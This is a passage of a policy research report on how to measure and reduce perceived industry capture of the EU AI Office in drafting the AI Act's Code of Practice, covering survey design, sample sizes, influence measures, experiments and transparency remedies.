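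Tyler and Jackson (2014) explain in *Popular legitimacy and the exercise of legal authority* that researchers usually measure legitimacy by combining a felt obligation to obey with trust and confidence in the institution. A typical question about obligation is whether people should accept police decisions even when they think the decisions are wrong. Combining the two measures can mislead, because someone who feels bound to obey a regulator but distrusts it gets the same middle score as someone with no strong views. Some people may also say they ought to obey when they mean that they have no choice.

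In *Conceptualizing Legitimacy, Measuring Legitimating Beliefs*, Levi, Sacks and Tyler (2009) measured obligation separately from its possible causes. They used a 2005 survey in which about 23,000 people in 18 African countries were asked whether they agreed with statements such as "The tax department always has the right to make people pay taxes", and with similar statements about the courts and the police. They then tested which other beliefs were associated with agreement.

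People who thought officials were honest and would enforce the law were about 17 percentage points more likely to accept these institutions' authority than people who thought the opposite. Believing that the government treated people fairly added about 8 points, and having had enough to eat over the past year added 2. Fairness mattered most for the tax department, at 11 points. These are correlations from a single survey, so they don't show that fair treatment led people to accept the institutions' authority. The question of whether the authorities would enforce the law against a top official who broke it is especially relevant to regulators, and a survey about the AI Office could include the same question about a large AI company.

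Gibson and Caldeira (2011), in *Has Legal Realism Damaged the Legitimacy of the U.S. Supreme Court?*, measured loyalty to the Court as an institution with six statements. The table paraphrases them and gives the share of Americans whose answer supported the Court.

| Statement | Answers supporting the Court |
|---|---|
| If the Court made many unpopular decisions, it might be better to abolish it | 75.6% |
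| The Court usually makes decisions that are right for the country | 70.7% |
| The Court is too independent and needs reining in | 59.2% |
| Judges who keep going against the majority should lose their posts | 54.9% |
| The Court should have less right to decide some controversial issues | 49.7% |
| The Court gets too involved in politics | 35.9% |

A pollster who used only one of these statements could report that three-quarters of Americans supported the Court, or that only a third did. Many people evidently thought the Court was too political and still wanted to keep it.

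Gibson and Caldeira also found that 57% of Americans thought judges often based decisions on their personal beliefs. People who saw judges as having discretion and political views did not, on the whole, support the Court less, but those who saw them as "little more than politicians in robes" did. People may similarly accept that AI Office officials have wide discretion and talk to companies, as long as they think the officials act on principle. A survey should therefore ask about favouritism directly rather than infer it from a belief that officials and companies are in close contact.

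Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen and Eva Knies (2017) developed a scale for trust in a particular government organisation, such as a municipality, covering competence, benevolence (whether the organisation cares about citizens' interests) and integrity. *Development and validation of the Trust in Government measure (TGM)* lists the scale's competence statements, which describe the municipality as capable, effective, skilful and expert, and adapts them to the US federal government. Questions about competence can't detect perceived capture, because a captured regulator may be highly expert, perhaps with the industry's help, so questions about benevolence and integrity are more relevant.

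The experiment on parliamentary hearings by Rasmussen and Reher separates process from outcome most clearly. Participants rated whether the process was fair, democratic and open to all relevant views, and whether the decision was right, best for the country's citizens and best for those affected. Rasmussen and Reher used factor analysis, which finds groups of questions that people tend to answer alike. The statements about the process formed one group, with loadings of 0.76 to 0.80 on one factor and close to zero on the other. The statements about the decision formed the second group, with loadings of 0.72 to 0.91.

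None of these statements asks whether a regulator favours the companies it regulates, so a survey about perceived capture needs new questions.

### Surveys of people who deal with regulators

Most of these scales were written for citizens, but many of the people who matter to the AI Office work for companies and campaign groups. TiGRE, an EU-funded research project on trust in regulation, surveyed regulated companies and interest groups, as well as legislators and officials, about finance, food safety and data protection (Bach, Gaspers and colleagues, 2021, *Methodological report on the TiGRE project expert survey*). The survey ran from December 2020 to March 2021 and covered nine countries, including Israel, and the EU institutions.

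Respondents rated how far they expected the main regulator to do its job competently, follow sound principles and take account of the interests of "organisations like mine". Bach and colleagues chose the phrase "organisations like mine" because a company can't expect a regulator to look after its particular interests, but can expect it to consider similar companies. The wording suits owners of small AI firms, who may think that officials care about AI companies but not about small ones.

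Bach and colleagues asked about distrust indirectly, because a direct question might have offended people or led them to give polite answers. They asked whether respondents' organisations should be "watchful" in case the regulator's actions harmed them. Maggetti, Papadopoulos and Guaschino (2023), in *Trust and Distrust in Regulatory Governance*, report that many respondents trusted their national regulator highly and were also watchful of it. A high trust score therefore doesn't rule out suspicion.

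Watchfulness isn't necessarily bad for a regulator. Respondents who combined it with high trust tended to think regulation worked well, and Maggetti and colleagues argue that "blind trust" could lead to capture. But high watchfulness went with less acceptance of how regulators reached their decisions. In all three sectors, regulators scored lower on considering respondents' interests than on competence or principles, which Maggetti and colleagues suggest may be why organisations stay watchful.

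Organisations in frequent contact also tended to trust each other more. Contact may build trust, or organisations may seek out those they already trust. In either case, a survey that mainly reached companies in regular contact with the AI Office would probably overestimate how much other companies trust it.

TiGRE also surveyed 5,765 citizens in six countries. Average trust in regulators was above the midpoint of the scale in every country, which Maggetti and colleagues tentatively attribute to regulators' expertise and independence from politicians. These results provide a rough benchmark for the AI Office but don't measure trust in it. The project ended in September 2023, according to CORDIS's *Trust in Governance and Regulation in Europe*, before the AI Act became law. The OECD's 2025 survey is more recent, but its questions about consultations concerned government in general.

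Comparisons with the benchmark also need to account for the age of the rules. Data protection, where the main EU rules dated only from 2018, had fewer high-trust relationships than finance or food safety. Maggetti and colleagues think this is because trust takes time to build. AI regulation is even newer, so low trust in the AI Office could reflect its age rather than suspicion of favouritism.

### Ten questions about the AI Office

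A short questionnaire could adapt the existing statements and add new ones about favouritism. Respondents would answer the first question on a scale from 0 to 10. For the rest, they would rate their agreement from 1 to 7 or answer "don't know".

| What it measures | Question or statement |
|---|---|
| General trust | How much do you trust public authorities in your country? |
| Fair procedure | The process for writing the Code was fair. |
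| Fair procedure | The drafters considered the views of everyone the Code affects. |
| Independence | The AI Office would penalise a large AI company if the evidence justified it. |
| Independence (reversed) | Large AI companies influence the AI Office more than their arguments deserve. |
| Consideration | The AI Office takes account of the interests of organisations like mine. |
| Obligation | The AI Office has the right to decide whether a company complies with the AI Act. |
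| Obligation | Companies should accept the AI Office's decisions even when they disagree. |
| Outcome | The Code asks the right things of AI companies. |
| Watchfulness | My organisation needs to watch out for AI Office decisions that could harm it. |

The public would answer about "people like me" and skip the statement on watchfulness. General trust comes first because Bach and colleagues followed OECD advice to ask broad questions before narrow ones. Researchers should report the beliefs separately, because a total score would bring back the problem of the four people who all answered four.

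A survey that asks whether people agree that the process was fair needs a follow-up question, because people can disagree for opposite reasons. CCIA thought providers had too little weight in the drafting, while campaigners thought providers had too much, so both might strongly disagree. Asking "Whose views, if anyone's, did the drafters give too much weight?" would distinguish the two views.

Many people will know nothing about the Code. Between 12% and 16% of Gibson and Caldeira's respondents answered "don't know" even to questions about how Supreme Court judges decide cases. A survey could first ask whether people have heard of the AI Office, as Bach and colleagues did for other regulators, and give a neutral description to those who haven't. Answers from people given the description would show their reaction to it, not an opinion they already held. The description shouldn't mention the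 provider workshops, because that might create the suspicion the survey is meant to measure.

### How many people to ask

A survey needs enough people to distinguish a real difference between groups from chance. For two groups of equal size, the number needed in each is

*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*²

where *d* is the difference between the groups in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers vary. The figure 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5% when no difference exists, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference that does exist. For a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, *n* is 15.68 ÷ 0.09, or about 175 people per group. If the standard deviation on a seven-point question is 1.5, that difference is 0.45 points. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations would take about 390 people per group, and detecting one of 0.5 would take about 63.

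The four groups that matter most to the AI Office need different approaches.

| Group | Whom to ask | What is realistic |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Adults in several member states | 1,000 or more from survey panels |
| Downstream firms | Small and large firms, sampled separately | At least 175 of each |
| Civil society | Every organisation that joined the drafting, including those that left | Perhaps 60 replies |
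| Providers | Every provider | A census, with interviews |

Low response rates are the main difficulty. Bach and colleagues received 1,484 usable replies from 8,195 addresses (18%), but only 41 from 496 (8%) at EU level. At the EU rate, getting 175 replies would take more than 2,100 invitations. About 350 organisations took part in drafting the Code without access to the provider workshops, and if 18% of them answered, researchers would have 63 replies. Comparing these with replies from 1,000 members of the public could detect a difference as small as about 0.36 standard deviations, but comparing them with another group of 63 could detect only differences of about 0.5 standard deviations or more.

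People who distrust the AI Office may be less willing to answer a survey about it, which would make the results too favourable. Researchers could check for this by telephoning a sample of those who didn't reply and asking them only two or three of the questions.

There are too few providers for this kind of comparison. Even if 20 signatories and 20 other providers all answered, a standard test would reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 standard deviations or more. A census of all providers would avoid sampling error, so a higher average score among signatories would be a fact about the existing companies, though not a reliable guide to future ones. One company could still change the result considerably. In a group of 20, a provider that changed its score from 1 to 7 would raise the average by 0.3 points.

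Surveying several employees at each provider would add less information than the number of answers suggests, because colleagues tend to think alike. If researchers surveyed five people at each of 20 companies, and half of the variation in answers was between companies, the 100 answers would contain about as much information as 33 independent ones. Interviews are a better use of the effort. An interviewer could speak separately to a lawyer and an engineer at each provider and ask about specific events, such as the last time the company decided not to tell the AI Office something, and the reasons for them.

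Repeating the survey would show whether opinions change when the Commission revises the Code. Detecting a change of 0.3 standard deviations would take 175 people in each of two separate samples. Surveying the same people twice would take only 88, if their two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.5. Researchers would need to start with about 132 people to allow for a third dropping out.

Researchers also need to choose their main comparison in advance. If they tested ten unrelated questions and no real differences existed, they would still have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm.

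### Reliability and comparability

The figure of 175 assumes that the questions measure each belief without error. Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of consistency, is close to 1 when people answer related questions similarly. It was 0.85 for Rasmussen and Reher's three statements about process and 0.90 for their statements about the decision, but only 0.67 for Gibson and Caldeira's six statements about the Supreme Court.

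The questionnaire for the AI Office has only two statements on fair procedure. If they were as closely related as Rasmussen and Reher's three, alpha would be about 0.79, and detecting a true difference of 0.3 standard deviations would take about 220 people per group. With an alpha of 0.67, it would take about 260. Researchers could raise alpha by asking almost the same question several times, but would learn little more about what people believe.

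Careless answers can also make real differences look smaller. Of the 11,247 people who completed both of Rasmussen and Reher's experiments, 1,832 failed a simple attention check, and the main results exclude them. In a larger sample that included inattentive people, the penalty for a hearing with neither side was about a fifth smaller.

Some people tend to agree with whatever they read. Five of Gibson and Caldeira's six statements criticise the Court, so such a person would seem hostile to it. Most statements in the AI Office questionnaire are favourable, so the same person would seem to support the Office. The reversed statement on independence would help researchers spot these respondents.

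Translation is another difficulty. Bach and colleagues used 15 versions of their questionnaire in ten languages, and tested it on 37 people with jobs similar to the respondents'. They told translators that "watchful" should suggest watching one's back, because a word that meant only "attentive" would not have measured distrust. "Undue influence" could also be hard to translate, which is one reason to ask respondents instead whether companies have more influence than their arguments justify.

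Even when a survey is translated well, respondents may use its rating scale differently. A German and a Polish respondent with the same opinion of the AI Office might choose 3 and 5 because they have different ideas of what "fair" requires. Before comparing averages, researchers should test whether people with the same opinion give similar answers across languages and groups. This test takes hundreds of respondents per language, so it would be feasible in surveys of the public but not in surveys of providers.

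A survey can partly account for respondents' different standards by also asking everyone to rate the same imaginary regulator. Respondents could read that its officials met three large firms in private and then adopted the rule they had already planned. If campaigners rated this regulator much lower than company lawyers did, some of the gap between the two groups' ratings of the AI Office would probably reflect different standards. This wouldn't work for people who guessed that the imaginary regulator was meant to be the AI Office.

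### Answers from people with an interest in the result

Lobbyists may use their survey answers to try to influence the Code. Companies that want a weaker Code and campaign groups that want a stronger one both have a reason to call the drafting unfair. Signatories may instead rate the AI Office too favourably because it supervises them. These biases may not cancel out, so a large sample doesn't solve the problem.

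Who runs the survey can affect whether people are willing to answer. Some people who received the TiGRE questionnaire were put off because it seemed to come from a company rather than scientists, and others worried about anonymity or found the questions too sensitive. Providers would have even more reason to worry about anonymity. xAI is the only company listed as having signed just the safety chapter, so a published table that sorted answers by chapters signed would reveal xAI's answers. A university could run the survey, keep the names from the Commission and publish results only for larger groups.

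Researchers can also ask respondents about other organisations. Because few people want to admit breaking the law, Bach and colleagues asked how far regulated companies in general complied with the rules, rather than asking about the respondent's own company. As in the World Bank survey on tax evasion, the drawback is that a person's view of other firms may not reflect what their own firm does.

Comparing public and private answers could expose some tactical complaints. If a company called the process rigged in the press but rated it fair in a confidential interview, the public accusation was probably insincere. Matching answers would be harder to interpret, because the company might be sincere or might have had its lawyers approve both answers. Questions about specific events are harder to answer tactically, because interviewers can check the details against meeting records or with other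 participants.

### What participants do

Participants' actions can help show how seriously to take a complaint, because acting usually demands more of them than answering a survey. The European Writers' Council called the drafting process flawed but stayed in it, whereas a survey of attitudes alone might have suggested that it was about to leave. At least four kinds of behaviour are worth recording.

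*Repeat attendance* is the share of organisations from one round that return for the next. The total number of participants is a poor substitute because it doesn't show turnover. If 200 organisations attend the first meeting and 80 are replaced by new ones before the second, the total stays at 200 although 40% of the original group has left. The Commission's totals for the Code's drafting barely changed, but there could have been similar turnover. Researchers should count large and small organisations separately and ask those that leave why they did, since some will have run out of money or staff.

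*The length and specificity of comments* may show how much effort participants make. Length alone mostly favours organisations with many lawyers, so it is better to compare an organisation's comments with its own earlier ones. Researchers could score specificity by giving a point each time a comment identifies a clause, proposes new wording, provides evidence or reveals a weakness in the commenter's own product. Revealing a weakness comes closest to candour. Two people should score each comment without knowing who wrote it, and report how often they agree. When several companies submit identical text, as Google and Microsoft did on discrimination, the text should count only once.

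*Partial signatures* show which commitments a company accepts and which it refuses. They are too rare for statistical analysis, but an interviewer could ask the company what would have persuaded it to sign the rest, and whether its view of the AI Office affected its decision.

*Voluntary disclosure* is the most valuable behaviour for a safety regulator and the hardest to interpret. A rise in reports could mean that companies trust officials more, or that their models are failing more often. A better measure is the share of known incidents that a company reported before officials heard about them elsewhere. By that measure, the break-in at Hugging Face would count against OpenAI if Benifei's account is right. The measure would miss incidents that nobody outside a company discovers, so a company that hid its failures well could score the same as one that had none.

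## How could one tell that the appearance, and not real capture, did the harm?

Organisations that think a regulator is captured may stop answering its consultations because it really is captured. Industry influence can make a rule worse and also make people suspicious. Organisations might then stop responding because officials ignored their comments, and would have stopped even if they had suspected nothing.

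An example with invented numbers shows how misleading this can be. Suppose 100 small organisations deal with a captured regulator and another 100 with a neutral one. The captured regulator ignores small organisations, so 60% of them leave, whether or not they suspect favouritism. Only 10% of those dealing with the neutral regulator leave, again regardless of suspicion.

| Regulator | Suspicious organisations | How many of them left | Unsuspicious organisations | How many of them left |
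|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captured | 80 | 48 | 20 | 12 |
| Neutral | 20 | 2 | 80 | 8 |
| Both together | 100 | 50 | 100 | 20 |

Suspicion has no effect in this example, because suspicious and unsuspicious organisations leave at the same rate under each regulator. But a researcher who pooled all 200 organisations would find that the suspicious ones were two and a half times as likely to leave.

Disappointment and general distrust can also make suspicion of capture look like the reason organisations withdraw. Losing an argument may lead an organisation both to call the process rigged and to lose interest in it. An organisation that distrusts all public bodies may suspect the regulator and ignore its consultations from the start. Researchers can survey organisations about both attitudes in advance, but to separate suspicion from capture they also need a measure of influence that doesn't depend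 on what anyone suspects.

### Measuring real influence

*Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) compares three methods. The easiest is to ask lobbyists or experts who has influence, but this measures perceived influence. On European trade policy, for example, campaign groups and business lobbyists each complained about the other's power.

Another method compares what a group wanted with what it got. Schneider and Baltz, whose work Dür describes, measured how much closer a government's position moved to a group's ideal:

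influence = |ideal − first position| − |ideal − final position|

Suppose a company wants a rule with a strictness of 20 out of 100, the first draft is at 60 and the final rule is at 45. The draft was 40 points from what the company wanted and the final rule is 25 points away, so the company's score is 40 − 25 = 15. It would get the same score if officials had softened the rule for their own reasons. If campaigners were pushing for 80 and the company's lobbying kept the rule at 60, its score would be zero even though it had influence.

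*Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014) found that estimates of lobbying success depend on whether researchers consider the "reversion point", which is what would apply if nobody adopted a new rule. Without the Code, providers would still have had to comply with the AI Act, so a company could dislike the final Code and still prefer it to having none.

The third method, process-tracing, follows a lobbyist's request through meetings and documents to the decision. It can miss influence when a step happened in private. Dür expects process-tracing to underestimate influence and comparing lobbyists' wishes with outcomes to overestimate it, and therefore recommends combining methods.

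Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied 1,526 US rules that the White House's budget office reviewed before publication. They used plagiarism-detection software to measure how much the text changed during the review, and compared the changes with meeting records. Lobbyists contacted the office about only 126 of the rules. Each additional meeting attended only by industry groups was associated with 2.3 percentage points more change.

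Haeder and Yackee found no such relationship for public interest groups, but this doesn't show that industry had more influence. The estimate for public interest groups was larger, at 5.0 points, but its standard error of 3.3 made it too imprecise to distinguish from either zero or the industry figure. The software also measured how much the text changed, not whom the changes helped. Haeder and Yackee warn that the link may not be causal.

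Individual requests can be more revealing. For one of these rules, a lobbying document included a request to delay applying the rule to an asthma drug, and the final version delayed it by a year. This suggests that lobbying influenced the rule, but doesn't prove it.

Comparing drafts of a rule misses whatever happened before the first draft. Libgober (2020), in *Meetings, Comments, and the Distributive Politics of Rulemaking*, describes how the US Federal Reserve regulated the fees that banks earn from debit card payments. Its staff decided early on to impose a fixed cap and proposed 12 cents per transaction. After 11,000 comments and a repeal bill that nearly passed the Senate, the cap rose to about 21 cents. Comparing drafts would show the nine-cent concession but not the earlier choice of a cap over looser standards.

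Early contact with officials is common, at least on some rules. Yackee surveyed participants in 19 US transport rulemakings, and 49 of the 126 who answered a question about such contact said they had spoken to officials outside the formal process before the agency proposed a rule. About half of them thought the contact had a moderate or large effect, though this too is only what they perceived.

Officials may also avoid a proposal because they expect a powerful group to object. Dür gives the example of EU farm policy, where the Commission probably anticipates how farm lobbies will react to reforms. But a change that looks like a concession may be one that officials wanted anyway. *Responsive or Preemptive Bureaucracy?* (Potter, 2013) proposes a model in which US agencies use comments from interest groups to win concessions from their political overseers.

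Meeting registers help establish when meetings took place but rarely show what anyone asked for. Libgober collected 904 Federal Reserve meeting logs, which listed attendees in detail but were vague about what lobbyists said. Many didn't identify the rule under discussion, and Libgober could match only 770 of the 904 to a rule.

Document requests can fill some gaps. In *Who feeds information to regulators?*, Beyers and Arras (2019) found no information about past consultations on the websites of four EU agencies and had to request lists of consultations and participants.

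To apply these methods to the Code, researchers could take a random sample of its provisions, since the most disputed ones may be unusual. They would list each organisation's requests, and two people who didn't know who had made them would judge whether the next draft moved towards each one. Researchers could then compare the dates of changes with those of meetings, and ask for the related emails and minutes. This would give a rough estimate of influence during the drafting, but couldn't prove that there was no capture.

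### Telling some participants about unequal access

An experiment can hold real influence constant without measuring it. Researchers could tell a randomly chosen half of the participants in a consultation about the regulator's private meetings. Both halves would still face the same officials and the same draft, so any difference in how they respond should come from what they were told.

1. A university and a regulator choose a real consultation and list the small firms and campaign groups eligible to answer it.
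2. Researchers randomly divide the list in two, balancing size and type of organisation. Everyone gets the same invitation, but one half also reads a true statement that officials are meeting large companies separately, and why. The other half reads an equally long true statement about the timetable.
3. Researchers record who replies. People who don't know which invitation an organisation received score its reply for specific evidence and candour.
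4. After the deadline, researchers ask both halves whether the regulator favours large companies.

If the informed half became more suspicious and sent fewer or less candid replies, this would support the claim that appearances do harm. If they became more suspicious but replied just as often and as candidly, this would count against it. If their suspicion didn't change, perhaps because everyone already knew about the meetings, the experiment wouldn't have tested the claim.

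The sample must be large enough for a null result to be informative. If 30% of organisations normally reply, the study needs about 290 organisations in each half of the sample to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 20%. To detect a fall to 25%, it needs about 1,250 in each half, which is more than took part in drafting the whole Code.

The experiment can show that knowing about unequal access changes behaviour, but not that the regulator is free of capture. Researchers would therefore need to run it where they have found little industry influence using other measures, or compare several regulators.

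A regulator has reason to refuse, since the experiment might reduce the number of replies and publicise the regulator's private meetings. The experiment also raises an ethical problem, even though every statement is true. Some organisations might give up a chance to influence a law that affects them, and others would not be told a fact they might want to know. Officials could reduce both harms by giving everyone the full information after the deadline and then reopening the consultation for two weeks. Organisations may also tell each other what they read, so researchers might have to send all members of the same association the same invitation.

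*Participation, Government Legitimacy, and Regulatory Compliance in Emerging Economies* (Malesky and Taussig) is the closest study to this design. It describes a field experiment with 1,200 Vietnamese firms on a draft regulation about hazardous chemicals in the workplace. A business chamber with government ties showed one group of firms a video about the chamber's general work and told a second group what the draft required. It gave a third group the same information about the draft and also asked them to comment on it.

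About a year later, the chamber sent safety experts to the firms. Firms that had been asked to comment were about 9 percentage points more likely than the first group to let the experts onto the factory floor. Counting every firm that refused entry as non-compliant, they complied with 42% of the relevant clauses, compared with 36% in the first group. Their belief that officials understood businesses like theirs also rose by 24 points, compared with 17 among the other firms.

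Firms responded this way even without changing the regulation. About 72% of those asked to comment offered nothing specific enough to affect it, and the effect on compliance was larger when Malesky and Taussig excluded the rest. Information alone didn't improve compliance, even when firms also received a report on changes to the draft, according to J-PAL's *Participation and Regulatory Compliance Amongst Firms in Vietnam*.

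Malesky and Taussig assigned the treatment at random, so their experiment is better evidence that process can change firms' conduct than the correlations from Australian nursing homes. However, about 30% of firms dropped out between visits, and experts could inspect only the firms that let them in. Malesky and Taussig also had not listed factory access as a measure of compliance in their registered plan.

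More importantly, Malesky and Taussig varied whether a firm could comment, not what it knew about other firms' access. Being able to comment may encourage firms more or less than learning about a rival's private meeting discourages them. They had hoped to tell one group about the participation of similar firms, which would have come closer to testing the effect of such knowledge, but dropped the idea because their sample was too small.

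### Before and after a disclosure

Researchers who can't run an experiment could use the delay between a private meeting and its disclosure. Suppose officials meet three large firms in March and publish a new draft in April, and a newspaper reports the meeting in June. If the meeting made the draft worse, outsiders could start leaving in April because of what they read in it, but the appearance of undue influence could drive them away only after the June report.

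Researchers would choose a second consultation by the same regulator, on a similar subject but with no such disclosure. They would follow the same organisations in each consultation for several rounds before June, to check that participation was changing at a similar rate in both. They would then compare the changes after the disclosure. If attendance among 100 small organisations fell from 60 to 45 in the affected consultation and from 62 to 57 in the other, the estimated effect would be a fall of 10 percentage points (15 minus 5).

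A sudden fall in participation after June in the affected consultation alone would support the claim, especially if the draft hadn't moved towards the large firms' requests. It would count against the claim if participation didn't fall, or if it began falling in April and didn't fall faster in June. If a newspaper also reported that the meeting changed the draft, readers would be reacting to evidence of influence as well as to the appearance of it.

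Timing matters because other events can affect participation. Libgober faced a similar problem when using share prices to study who gained from Federal Reserve rules, and so compared prices within minutes and hours of an announcement. Firms that had met officials before a proposal gained more than their most similar competitors that hadn't. Organisations take weeks to decide whether to answer a consultation, which leaves much more time for a new draft or an election to affect that decision.

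Journalists are also more likely to investigate a meeting when the resulting rule looks bad. Researchers could avoid some of this bias by studying registers that officials publish on fixed dates, though few people may read them. The other consultation may also be a flawed comparison, because its participants read the same newspapers and may lose trust in the regulator too. Since nobody withholds information for the study, the ethical problems are smaller than in the experiment, as long as researchers don't arrange a leak themselves.

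The Code's drafting can't provide this test, because outsiders had no further draft to comment on after campaigners published their report on the provider workshops.

### Working groups with different access rules

Consultations with different access rules usually differ in many other ways, so comparing them is less simple than it seems. In the consultations that Beyers and Arras studied, regulated businesses made up 29% of participants at the EU's food safety agency and 86% at its energy agency. The law required the food agency, but not the energy agency, to consult other interests. However, it also required the banking agency to do so, and regulated businesses still made up 86% of participants there, so the subject of a consultation may matter more than the rules.

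Low participation may not reflect suspicion either. Across the 358 consultations, 65% of participants took part only once. Many were probably interested in just one subject, so researchers need to know how many organisations normally return before they conclude that an access rule drove some away.

A regulator could make a fairer comparison by assigning access rules at random. Suppose it has twelve working groups on subjects of similar difficulty. In four, large companies get no separate meetings. In another four, they meet the drafters privately while the text can still change. In the last four, they meet the drafters privately only after the text is settled, to ask practical questions about applying it. Researchers would record how many small firms and campaign groups returned to work on the next version, and how specific their comments were.

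Private meetings held after a group's text was settled can't have changed that text. If fewer outsiders returned to groups with these late meetings than to groups with none, that would be strong evidence that the appearance of private access does harm. If participation fell only where meetings took place while the text was still open, real influence, or a reasonable fear of it, would be a better explanation. Equal participation in all twelve groups would count against the claim, unless outsiders hadn't noticed the meetings. Officials should publish the dates of the meetings and the dates when the texts were settled, but this might reassure careful readers and so hide an effect that would appear among less attentive ones.

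Twelve groups is also a very small sample. When four groups are compared with four others, the eight can be divided in 70 ways, so the most extreme result in the expected direction would occur by chance once in 70 times. The Code had only four working groups, which could be split two and two in just six ways. Organisations may also join several groups and carry their suspicions from one to another.

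The ethical objection is harder to overcome, because officials would be giving large companies better access for the sake of research. A regulator could limit the harm by using the design only for minor matters, such as the layout of a reporting form. But outsiders might tolerate private meetings about a form that they would resent if the meetings were about a safety rule.

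## What reduces suspicion without shutting out expertise?

A regulator could end suspicion about private meetings by holding none, but it would probably write worse rules. Providers know far more than officials about how their models fail, which tests work and what safeguards cost. Officials who never spoke to providers might require a test that engineers in the industry know is useless.

The European Commission often defends its contacts with industry by citing its need for expertise. In a February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman about AI standards, it argued that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes "highly technical profiles and industry expertise". That is a good reason for officials to listen to companies, but not a reason to keep what they hear secret.

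### Publishing meetings and submissions

If officials publish what companies tell them while the text can still change, others can correct mistakes and answer weak arguments. This is why the promised minutes of the Code's provider workshops mattered. A complete register of meetings also offsets the bias in news coverage, because it includes the routine meetings with small firms that newspapers wouldn't report.

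Openness doesn't reliably make people more trusting. In *Transparency of Public Decision-Making*, Grimmelikhuijsen (2010) found that people given more detail about a Dutch local council's meetings thought the council less competent than people given none. *Do We Really Want to Know?* (de Fine Licht, 2011), an experiment on how Swedish health services set priorities, found that openness could lower trust in health care. Detailed records may show people disagreements and trade-offs that they wouldn't see in the final decision.

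Lower trust is sometimes the right response to disclosure. If minutes show that officials copied a company's wording into a rule without asking why, readers ought to trust those officials less. A regulator that judged disclosure only by public trust ratings would therefore have a reason to stop publishing when the public most needed the information.

The main drawback of publishing minutes is that engineers may stop admitting faults in meetings if rivals can read about them a week later. Officials could limit this by keeping a model's weaknesses confidential. They could still publish every request to change a rule, with the company's name and the date, because companies rarely have a good reason to hide such requests.

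The Commission has resisted disclosure of this kind. It met Thorn, an organisation that sells software for detecting abuse images, while it was preparing a law against child sexual abuse. A journalist asked for documents about the meetings. According to the International Ombudsman Institute's *Ombudsman regrets Commission approach to access to documents request concerning EU legislation*, the Ombudsman wanted them released so that the public could check how outside input had shaped the proposal. The Commission refused to give greater access to four of the documents.

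### Reasons for accepting or rejecting comments

Officials can also publish a response to each main request, saying whether they accepted it and why. This addresses the frustration that Folger linked to poorly justified decisions. For the Code, it would have meant explaining why large-scale discrimination moved to the list of optional risks between the second and third drafts.

*When Does Transparency Generate Legitimacy?* (2014), by de Fine Licht and three colleagues, suggests that explaining a decision afterwards can do about as much for its legitimacy as letting people watch officials make it. If so, a regulator could hold some confidential discussions and still reassure outsiders. In the Vietnamese experiment, however, firms that received a report on changes to the draft didn't comply better than others. But those firms hadn't been asked for comments, so the report wasn't a response to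 anything they had requested.

Writing reasons takes time. The chairs received 354 submissions on the Code's first draft and had three weeks between the comment deadline and the second draft. If each reply took an hour, replying to all of them would have taken each of the thirteen chairs about 27 hours. Grouping similar requests would have shortened the work considerably.

Written reasons can also mislead. If a company's request has a respectable legal argument behind it, officials who gave in to the company can cite the argument and leave out the company's influence. The response should therefore name everyone who asked for the change, so that readers can at least see whose request succeeded.

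### Equal sessions and balanced committees

Giving each group its own workshop would not give participants equal time to speak, because the groups differ greatly in size. A little over 30 companies could attend the provider workshops for the Code, and about 350 other organisations could not. In a two-hour session, each of 30 companies would have four minutes to speak, while each of 350 organisations would have about 20 seconds. Civil society would need several sessions, or delegates whom the organisations chose themselves.

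The timing of a session matters as much as its length, since one held as late as civil society's workshop on the Code may come after the main decisions. Equal sessions also achieve little if companies can arrange individual meetings afterwards, so the same limits have to apply to those meetings.

Balanced committees have the best experimental support of these measures, at least for their effect on opinions of the process. Belgian citizens and company leaders both rated the mixed committee highest, which suggests that a regulator can reassure outsiders without excluding companies. Rasmussen and Reher designed an experiment with 3,000 people in Denmark to test whether open consultation reduces the harm that unequal representation does to legitimacy (*Public opinion, consultation type & citizen assessments of unequal interest representation*). Belgian citizens preferred the mixed committee to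 an open online consultation, which gives some reason to doubt that openness alone will be enough.

It is less clear whether a better procedure makes people accept an unwelcome decision. Jonathan Zeitlin and colleagues (2022) studied this with linked experiments on pesticide regulation in six EU countries, summarised by ACES, a European studies centre at the University of Amsterdam. They first tested how the design of a decision-making procedure affected public support for it. They then asked people whether farmers should be allowed to use glyphosate, a controversial weedkiller, and whether they would accept the opposite decision if it came from a procedure they supported. Support for the procedure made people more willing to accept a decision they didn't want.

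In the Belgian experiment, by contrast, the choice of committee had no significant effect on acceptance of the packaging ban. The results may differ because Zeitlin and colleagues asked people to predict how they would react to losing under a procedure they had already endorsed. Some may have said they would accept the loss to be consistent, whereas the Belgian participants had endorsed nothing beforehand. The pesticide study is still a reason to ask people which procedure they want before designing one.

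A seat on a committee doesn't guarantee much influence either. Four organisations, representing small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions, follow the committee that writes standards for the AI Act. The consumer organisation has experts in every working group, and the small-business organisation leads the group on risk management. From the European Commission's description, the environmental organisation seems to monitor the work without taking an active part in technical discussions. A chart of the committee's membership would show all four as represented, despite these differences in involvement.

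### Paying for other sources of expertise

Grants can keep poorer groups involved even if they remain suspicious. In the worked example of a group deciding whether to comment, one reported closed meeting reduces the expected benefit of commenting to 12.3, so the poorer group, with costs of 16, does not comment. A grant of 5 would make commenting worthwhile again without changing the group's opinion of the regulator. After a second closed meeting, the expected benefit falls to 7.5, and the grant would have to exceed 8.5.

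The Commission already pays for participation in standard-setting beyond AI. On average it gives the consumer organisation €1.37 million a year, the environmental one €833,000 and the trade unions €366,000. The small-business organisation has received €1.65 million in grants for particular projects. The Commission says that this money offsets most of their costs, but that they still struggle with how long the work takes and with a shortage of people who understand standards.

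Groups that depend on the Commission for money may hesitate to criticise it, and companies may accuse officials of paying for the opinions they want to hear. Multi-year grants from a body that has no part in writing the rule would reduce both problems.

Officials can also rely less on companies by hiring their own experts. In February 2025 about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the draft AI standards and found several problems, including with the level of detail in the technical requirements. The Commission also decided that an existing international standard for managing AI was unsuitable for the Act's rules on quality management, partly because it used "risk" in a different sense. Officials who can make these judgments themselves can listen to companies without having to take their word. Hiring experts is expensive, though, and the AI Office's safety unit has only about 40 people.

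### Shares, board seats and the AI envoy

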